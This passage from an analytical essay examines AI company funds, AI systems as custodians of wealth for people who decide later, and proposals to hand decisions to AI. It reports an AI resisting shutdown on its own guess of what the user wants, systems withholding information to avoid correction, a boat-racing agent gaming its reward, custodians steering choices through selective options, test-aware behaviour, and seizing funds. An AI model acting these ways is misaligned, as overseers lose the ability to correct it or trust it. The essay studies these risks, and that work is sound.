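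These figures leave out the other companies and assume that share prices stay the same. If AI replaces many workers, the companies that make it may become far more valuable, so a fund of AI shares could grow just when people needed it. This is a good argument against immediately selling the shares to buy a safer mix of investments, as an ordinary endowment would. The argument is stronger for a public fund that owns part of every leading company than for Anthropic's, because a worker might lose her job to an OpenAI system in the same year that Anthropic's shares collapsed.

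### The arrangements compared

The table treats the Sanders and Altman proposals together, because Congress would have to settle most of the details of either one.

| | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation | Proposed public funds | Existing federal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds title** | An LLC that Anthropic wholly owns | The foundation, a nonprofit | The federal government | The federal government |
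| **Who may change the purpose** | Anthropic, unless it binds itself | The foundation's board, within charity law | Congress | Congress, which could assign one |
| **Who can sue** | Probably only Anthropic's stockholders | State attorneys general, and donors in limited cases | Probably nobody, unless Congress allows it | Probably nobody, unless Congress allows it |
| **Payout rule** | None announced as of October 2026 | Left largely to the board | Whatever Congress sets | None, as income returns to the government |
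| **What is published** | An outline of the plan, with governance details promised | Annual tax filings | Whatever Congress requires | Individual deals |

### The most serious gaps

Stockholders could most plausibly sue over Anthropic's fund, because Delaware allows those with a large enough holding to claim that a public benefit corporation's directors have failed to balance its goals. But stockholders gain when the fund gives nothing away, so they are unlikely to spend money on a lawsuit that would reduce the value of their own shares. A laid-off worker who thinks the fund was meant for her has no claim, since Anthropic has not promised her anything.

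Anthropic could also take the shares back, unless it adopts rules that prevent this. If the company badly needed cash to pay for computers in 2031, the LLC could sell its shares to the public and lend the money to its parent. The directors might sincerely believe that keeping Anthropic in business was the best thing they could do for humanity. Ireland's parliament reasoned in much the same way when it used the country's pension savings to rescue the banks.

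Anthropic could close much of this gap while keeping the flexibility it wants. The fund's rules could permanently bar it from returning money to the company and require that its money go to charity if it closes. They could also name an outside enforcer, like that of a Cayman STAR trust. The fund could still pay workers one year and hospitals the next. A minimum payout would restrict it more, but without one the fund could hold its shares indefinitely without breaking a rule.

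The right to sue matters less for a public fund, because Congress could change the law a court would enforce. The Hoover essay describes how Congress changed Social Security, the federal pension program, whose original act of 1935 provided for large reserves. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator, feared that investing the reserves in companies would give Washington too much power over business, and Congress limited them to government bonds. Within four years of the act, Congress had largely abandoned the plan to build up reserves and was paying pensions mainly from current taxes.

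Canada gives its national pension fund stronger protection. The fund holds more than C$700 billion, its assets are legally separate from the government's budget, and its board chooses its own investments. Changing the law that governs it requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces, so one parliament cannot redirect the money in a bad year. An ordinary US law could not give the same protection, because Congress can repeal its own laws without asking the states. A constitutional amendment would be safer, but it needs the approval of three-quarters of the states.

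A public fund would also need a use that people expect to benefit from. Canadian workers pay into their pension fund and expect to draw on it, so they have a reason to object if a government raids it. Americans would have no such claim on a fund whose income went into the general budget. A yearly dividend would give them one, but Alaska's experience suggests they might then resist spending the money on anything else, including help for the workers who had lost the most to AI.

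## AI systems gathering resources for people who decide later

People manage the funds that AI companies have set up so far, but AI systems might one day gather and invest wealth themselves while their owners decide what to do with it. In September 2019, Paul Christiano explained how this could let people postpone their hardest decisions without losing the means to act on them. His argument depends on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption.

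### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano hopes that if humans controlled 99 percent of the world's resources, and AI systems with goals that nobody intended controlled the other 1 percent, humans would still end up with at least 99 percent of the resources of the future on average. The usual example of such a goal is making as many paperclips as possible.

The argument, which he takes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, relies on symmetry. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the paperclip AI. If that AI finds a good way to increase its wealth, each group can have its own AI systems do the same thing and put the money in the group's account. All 100 parties should then do equally well, which leaves the humans with 99 percent of the wealth. Taylor's proofs cover only narrow kinds of games, so they support the argument but don't establish it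 for the real world.

The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an AI with unintended goals could do to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something comparable and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. An AI that wants to make paperclips has the advantage of knowing its goal, while people disagree about what a good future would contain. But money, computers and land are useful for almost any purpose, so unless people object to gathering them, they can compete for these resources first and spend the next century debating how to use them.

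Christiano lists 11 ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might fail at alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their users want. They would then have no AI systems of their own to help them copy anyone's strategy. The assumption could also fail because of threats. A paperclip AI could threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and people who care about the world could not copy that strategy.

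People also spend money on things other than the future. If the paperclip AI saves everything and humans save only a tenth of their resources, the AI will hold about 9 percent of what is saved instead of 1 percent. Christiano suggests that the majority might win some of this back by taxing savers. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. That seems too generous for threats, which may take very few resources to make.

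### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments below Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI system that defers to its user will act on the user's mistakes. Suppose Anna tells her AI system to put $100,000 into her cousin's restaurant. A deferential system does so, while a paperclip AI invests the same amount more profitably. Anna might also reject a profitable plan because it is too complicated for her to follow. Dai concluded that deferring to users tends to make an AI system less competitive.

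Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind. Anna would tell the system to make money and keep her in control of the profits, or to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", without specifying which business to start. The system could then use all of its skill to decide how.

Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writing had described systems that follow much narrower wishes. Christiano replied that the system should follow Anna's "preferences-on-reflection", roughly what she would prefer if she had thought the matter through. This makes the system more competitive but weakens her control. Dai pointed out that if the system believed Anna would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano thought that a system that understood people well would be right on average when it declined to defer.

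This is little comfort to the people whose systems are wrong, since they could not correct those systems. In 1894, The Spectator proposed spending old bequests as their founders would probably wish today, which required a similar guess. But Anna, unlike those dead founders, would be telling the system to stop.

### The AI system as a custodian

Anna is both founder and beneficiary, and the AI system is the custodian. It must increase her money lawfully, keep it under her control and hand it over when she has decided what to do. She can check the accounts herself and dismiss the system if she dislikes what she finds.

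Christiano's larger example is harder to describe in this way. The founders are everyone who owns something now, and the beneficiaries presumably include people born later. The example includes no one to check the accounts or remove a custodian, because he was describing a competition, not designing an institution. The humans' 99 percent also belongs to particular people, companies and governments rather than to a common fund, and most people own very little of it. If every owner's AI system served its owner faithfully, humans could keep 99 percent while most of them had almost no say in the future.

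The law does not yet allow an AI system to be a trustee. In *AI and trusteeship* (2025), Lloyd Brown explains that AI has no legal personality in England, and that trustees may delegate tasks only to legal persons. Ben could use AI to keep records or work out each grandchild's share, but he would have to make the decisions and would be liable for mistakes. Brown rejects Anselmo Reyes's view that AI could be an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it.

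American lawyers have suggested a way around the rule. In the podcast episode *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (Murphy, 2025), the trustee is a limited liability company whose operating agreement requires its human manager to follow an AI system's directions. The founder would train the system on her emails, journals and answers to hypothetical questions so it could decide as she would have. Murphy imagines a court asking such a system whether Beryl Buck would have wanted to help people outside Marin County.

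Murphy recognizes that this could extend the founder's control forever. It also might not settle the uncertainty, because the answer from a system trained on what Buck wrote before her bequest grew so large would still be a guess about how the extra money would have changed her mind. That answer would probably sound more certain than a judge's, which could make a poor guess harder to challenge.

### Instructions that leave gaps

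Telling an AI system to "acquire flexible influence" leaves out almost everything a custodian needs to know. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such instructions to contracts, which can never cover every situation. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score highly by driving in circles around the targets without finishing the race.

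People sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose, planning to renegotiate when they know more or expecting a court to fill them. Holding assets for a later decision also leaves a choice open, but it works only if the custodian behaves sensibly in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box she carries across a room, under a contract that doesn't cover a vase in her path. She walks around the vase because she knows that courts, employers and neighbors would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that AI systems will need a way to consult laws and social norms outside their instructions.

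Agency law, which governs people who act for others, imposes a duty of loyalty to cover what their instructions leave out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that this duty exists because nobody can spell out every wish in advance. But a legal duty does not by itself make an AI system loyal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents can deceive and manipulate their users, and that they may fail to serve a user's interests even if they have no self-interest.

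How people reward the custodian also matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research showing that strong rewards for an easily measured task can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get less creative teaching. A fund's size is easier to measure than its beneficiaries' freedom to choose. If Anna's system earns rewards only for growth, it may tie up her money in investments that she can't sell when she decides.

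### The company behind the custodian

Ben remains the same person from one day to the next, but a developer can change Anna's AI system overnight. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) therefore places the duties on the developer, arguing that when people come to rely on an AI assistant over a long period, the company that controls it owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candor. A user who has spent months sharing her plans with an assistant cannot see how the company trains it or why its advice has changed.

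Lange argues that a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody suffers. He compares it to the case of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business from which she personally profits. She has done wrong even if the business succeeds, because nobody can rely on her judgment. A developer should remove such a conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, or stop the activity if that is also impossible.

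Suppose the developer charges Anna 1 percent of her fund each year. The developer then earns more the longer she takes to decide, so it has a reason to train the system to recommend further thought. A flat fee for the whole job would reduce this conflict of interest. Lange also wants developers to record the reasons for decisions that affect users, warn users before important changes and let independent reviewers publish what they find. These measures would help Anna, but they depend on an outsider having enough access to notice when the developer ignores them.

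Banks and other platforms also have power over the custodian. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a dispute over whether a platform may block an AI agent that a user has authorized to operate her account. If the platform has an absolute veto, users may invest too little in their agents. If users have an absolute right, the agents may ignore the harm they do to others. The paper proposes a compromise that protects agents that meet verifiable standards for safety and accountability. Anna could not rely on her custodian if her bank could block it without a reason, but she would not want every bank to admit every agent.

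### Courts and the power of removal

A court can control a person because a person has property, a reputation and a body that it can put in prison. An AI system has none of these, so a judge must act through the people and companies that run it. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that nothing should manage a business unless the law can hold it to account. Rhee proposes that owners write duties into a contract, approve certain decisions themselves, monitor the system and keep the power to remove it. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, warns that accountability in family businesses could suffer as trustees use AI to make decisions while trust law erodes.

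Removing an AI system is simple while it runs on a company's computers and its money is in a bank. A judge can order the company to switch it off and the bank to freeze the account. Removal becomes much harder if the system has copies in several countries or controls the computers it runs on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a system with a fixed goal may resist changes to the goal, or withhold information so that people don't change it. A system that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to accept correction, at least until it becomes confident.

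The accounts also need an independent check. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that agency law requires an agent to keep the property of the person it acts for separate and account for it. An AI custodian could record every transaction, but 1MDB's auditors relied partly on false documents, so Anna's auditor should get the balances directly from the bank. Decisions are harder to audit than balances. Brown points out that English trustees need not give reasons for their decisions, and that people often can't follow how an AI system reached its answer. A beneficiary could therefore receive accurate accounts without learning why the decisions were made.

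### Hearing the beneficiaries

Unlike Anna, who can complain about her own money, a person born in 2090 can't complain about a fund that loses everything in 2060. This is the problem in *Morice*, where the court insisted that somebody must be able to enforce a trust. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) argues that purpose trusts push aside people with rights and concentrate power in trustees. Her examples include trusts for AI companions. She would impose stricter duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on how much property such trusts can hold.

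A cap would particularly suit an AI custodian for humanity, since it would limit the damage a bad custodian could do. But a cap conflicts with Christiano's argument, which depends on humans keeping up with competitors that accept no cap. Many smaller funds with different custodians would serve both aims better than one large fund. People who distrusted one custodian could at least compare it with the others.

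An enforcer, as in a Cayman STAR trust, could represent people who don't exist yet. A human enforcer might need AI to understand what the AI custodian was doing, and that AI should come from a different developer. The enforcer would also have to judge what later people would want, although the purpose of waiting was to let them decide for themselves.

### Influence over the later choice

A custodian can keep assets safe and still take the decision about how to use them away from the beneficiaries. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains how this can happen in a company that uses AI to support decisions. If the system selects the options managers see and frames the trade-offs, it can gain real authority even though the managers still approve every decision.

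Suppose Anna asks her AI system in 2050 what she could do with her money. It gives her five options, and four of them leave the money under its management. Everything it tells her is true and she makes the final choice, but she might never learn that her town needed a clinic she could have funded.

Christiano lists persuasion as one way strategy-stealing could fail. If an AI system serves whatever its user wants, a rival can change what the user wants instead of attacking the system. Some ideas may also be easier to persuade people of than others, which would give people with simple ideologies an advantage that the rest could not copy. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under controlled conditions, but he doubts they would accept this.

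Human custodians influence later choices too. Alaska's first dividends gave hundreds of thousands of people a reason to defend the next ones. An AI system that talks to Anna every day for 25 years could influence her more, and nobody would vote on it. She should get her options from an adviser that neither manages the fund nor gains from her choice. She would still have to protect her judgment in the years before she asks for advice, which is harder.

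### Comparing AI with human trustees

An AI custodian might still be more faithful than a person. It has no relatives to give jobs to, and it doesn't retire or forget what the founder said. It may cost much less than the Bishop Estate's trustees did, and it could consider every beneficiary's circumstances before each payment.

Brown thinks AI cannot yet make the finer judgments, such as the one required in a 1987 case. A woman's heir claimed 46/80ths of the shares in a company that owned a hotel in Torquay, worth about £3 million. A majority stake is worth more per share than a minority one, so giving him the shares would have been unfair to the other beneficiaries, and the court had the trustees sell all the shares. Brown's view of AI's abilities already looks wrong, since the value of a majority stake is standard finance and AI systems now do much harder reasoning. His legal objection is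 stronger, because an AI with good judgment is still not a person anyone can sue.

AI custodians are also easier to test than human trustees, because a developer can put copies of an AI system through a thousand invented temptations, such as bribes, without any copy remembering the other tests. The results would be useful only if the system behaved the same way when it believed that the money was real. Even then, copies share their faults, so 1,000 copies of one system might all fail in the same week, whereas a few of 1,000 human trustees may steal in any year.

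Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input could also be evidence of good alignment. A badly aligned system loses more by asking, because people will overrule it more often on decisions important to its goals. But a system could ask often about trivial matters and never about important ones, so testers would have to check what it asked about.

The most convincing evidence would probably come from comparing AI systems with human trustees of similar funds over a long period, with outside auditors who did not know which kind of custodian had made each decision. The comparison would need to include failed funds and measure how often the human trustees cheated.

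### When the fund outgrows the economy

Suppose an AI custodian manages 5 percent of all the world's wealth. It earns 8 percent a year and reinvests everything, while total wealth grows by 4 percent. After *t* years, its share is:

0.05 × (1.08 ÷ 1.04)^*t*

After 50 years, the fund holds about a third of all wealth. If it had spent half of its return each year, it would have grown at 4 percent a year and its share would have stayed at 5 percent.

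The assumptions become less plausible as the fund's share grows. If total wealth grows by 4 percent a year, everyone else's wealth can grow by about 3.8 percent at first, but by only 2 percent by year 50. By year 61, the fund holds half of all wealth and other people's wealth has stopped growing. Before year 80, the formula puts the fund's share above 100 percent.

Something would have to change long before then. A small fund can earn twice the average return by finding unusually good investments, but if a fund owned a third of everything, its own returns would make up much of the average. Its trades would also move prices against it, and its reinvestment might make the whole economy grow faster. Governments would probably step in too, as Parliament did over Thellusson's far smaller fortune.

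The example is also a case where strategy-stealing fails. If everyone else could copy the fund, their wealth would also grow at 8 percent, and the fund's share would stay at 5 percent. A custodian that gains a third of the world's wealth must have some advantage that others lack, and they would be right to worry about what that advantage was.

A larger fund also gives an AI custodian more reason to keep it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Such a system might choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. A misaligned custodian trained this way might prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to seize the fund. But the method works best when such an attempt could easily fail.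 If a custodian controlled so much that it was sure to succeed, risk aversion would give it no reason to accept the smaller payment.

### Delaying claims on space

People may be able to avoid this kind of race for some of the largest resources, which are in space. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues for delaying large-scale claims on them. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Most of the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. MacAskill fears that the rule will be "seizers keepers", where whoever arrives first keeps what they find.

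He suggests that governments could ban certain claims or require international approval for them. They could also agree now on rules that would take effect later, for example once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, and it might meet little resistance while such travel seems remote.

MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Intelsat, an international satellite network, began under interim agreements, and their temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later. Expiry dates would keep one generation from settling questions it does not yet understand, such as who should own other stars.

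Waiting protects the later choice without requiring anyone to trust a custodian, and little is lost if the resources will still be there. Christiano himself notes that space changes over vast periods, while human decisions may shift the start of settlement by only decades. He adds that a majority can sometimes stop a minority from doing harm instead of doing the same.

An agreement to delay gathering space resources would be hard to enforce. If one country broke it, those that waited might never catch up, so each would have a reason to prepare in secret. MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to delay, and he also considers how to divide space resources more fairly. Preparing to gather resources might be a sensible precaution in case an agreement fails, but visible preparations could make other countries less willing to sign one.

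### Letting AI systems make the choice

Christiano and MacAskill want to leave later people free to choose. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought's newsletter, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would choose well. He would eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that study moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. He expects such systems to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with rapid change.

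He argues against waiting for humans because more time and better advice may not help. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and few consult philosophers before choosing a career. He guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable moral views would be worth more than ten times as much as one that nobody steered toward any moral goal. If he is right, an honest custodian could guard humanity's resources for a century and then hand them to people who waste most of them. But his guess depends on moral theories that he admits philosophers still dispute.

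He sets six conditions for handing decisions to AI systems. They should be aligned, good at philosophy, unwilling to lock in their current values, consistent over time and far more intelligent than people. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree, to prevent one developer from taking power. He would test philosophical ability partly by surveying professional philosophers, but they may be poor judges of a system whose conclusions they find bizarre.

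Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by comparing it to electing representatives. He also expects most future minds to be digital, and thinks that excluding them from power would disenfranchise far more beings. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided how to use the rest of space.

The comparison with elections is weak because voters can dismiss their representatives. He says that an early handover should be reversible, through a legal process that lets humans take back control. But he also says that a full handover would give AI systems control of the legal system, so humans who wanted their power back would have to ask those systems to enforce their own removal.
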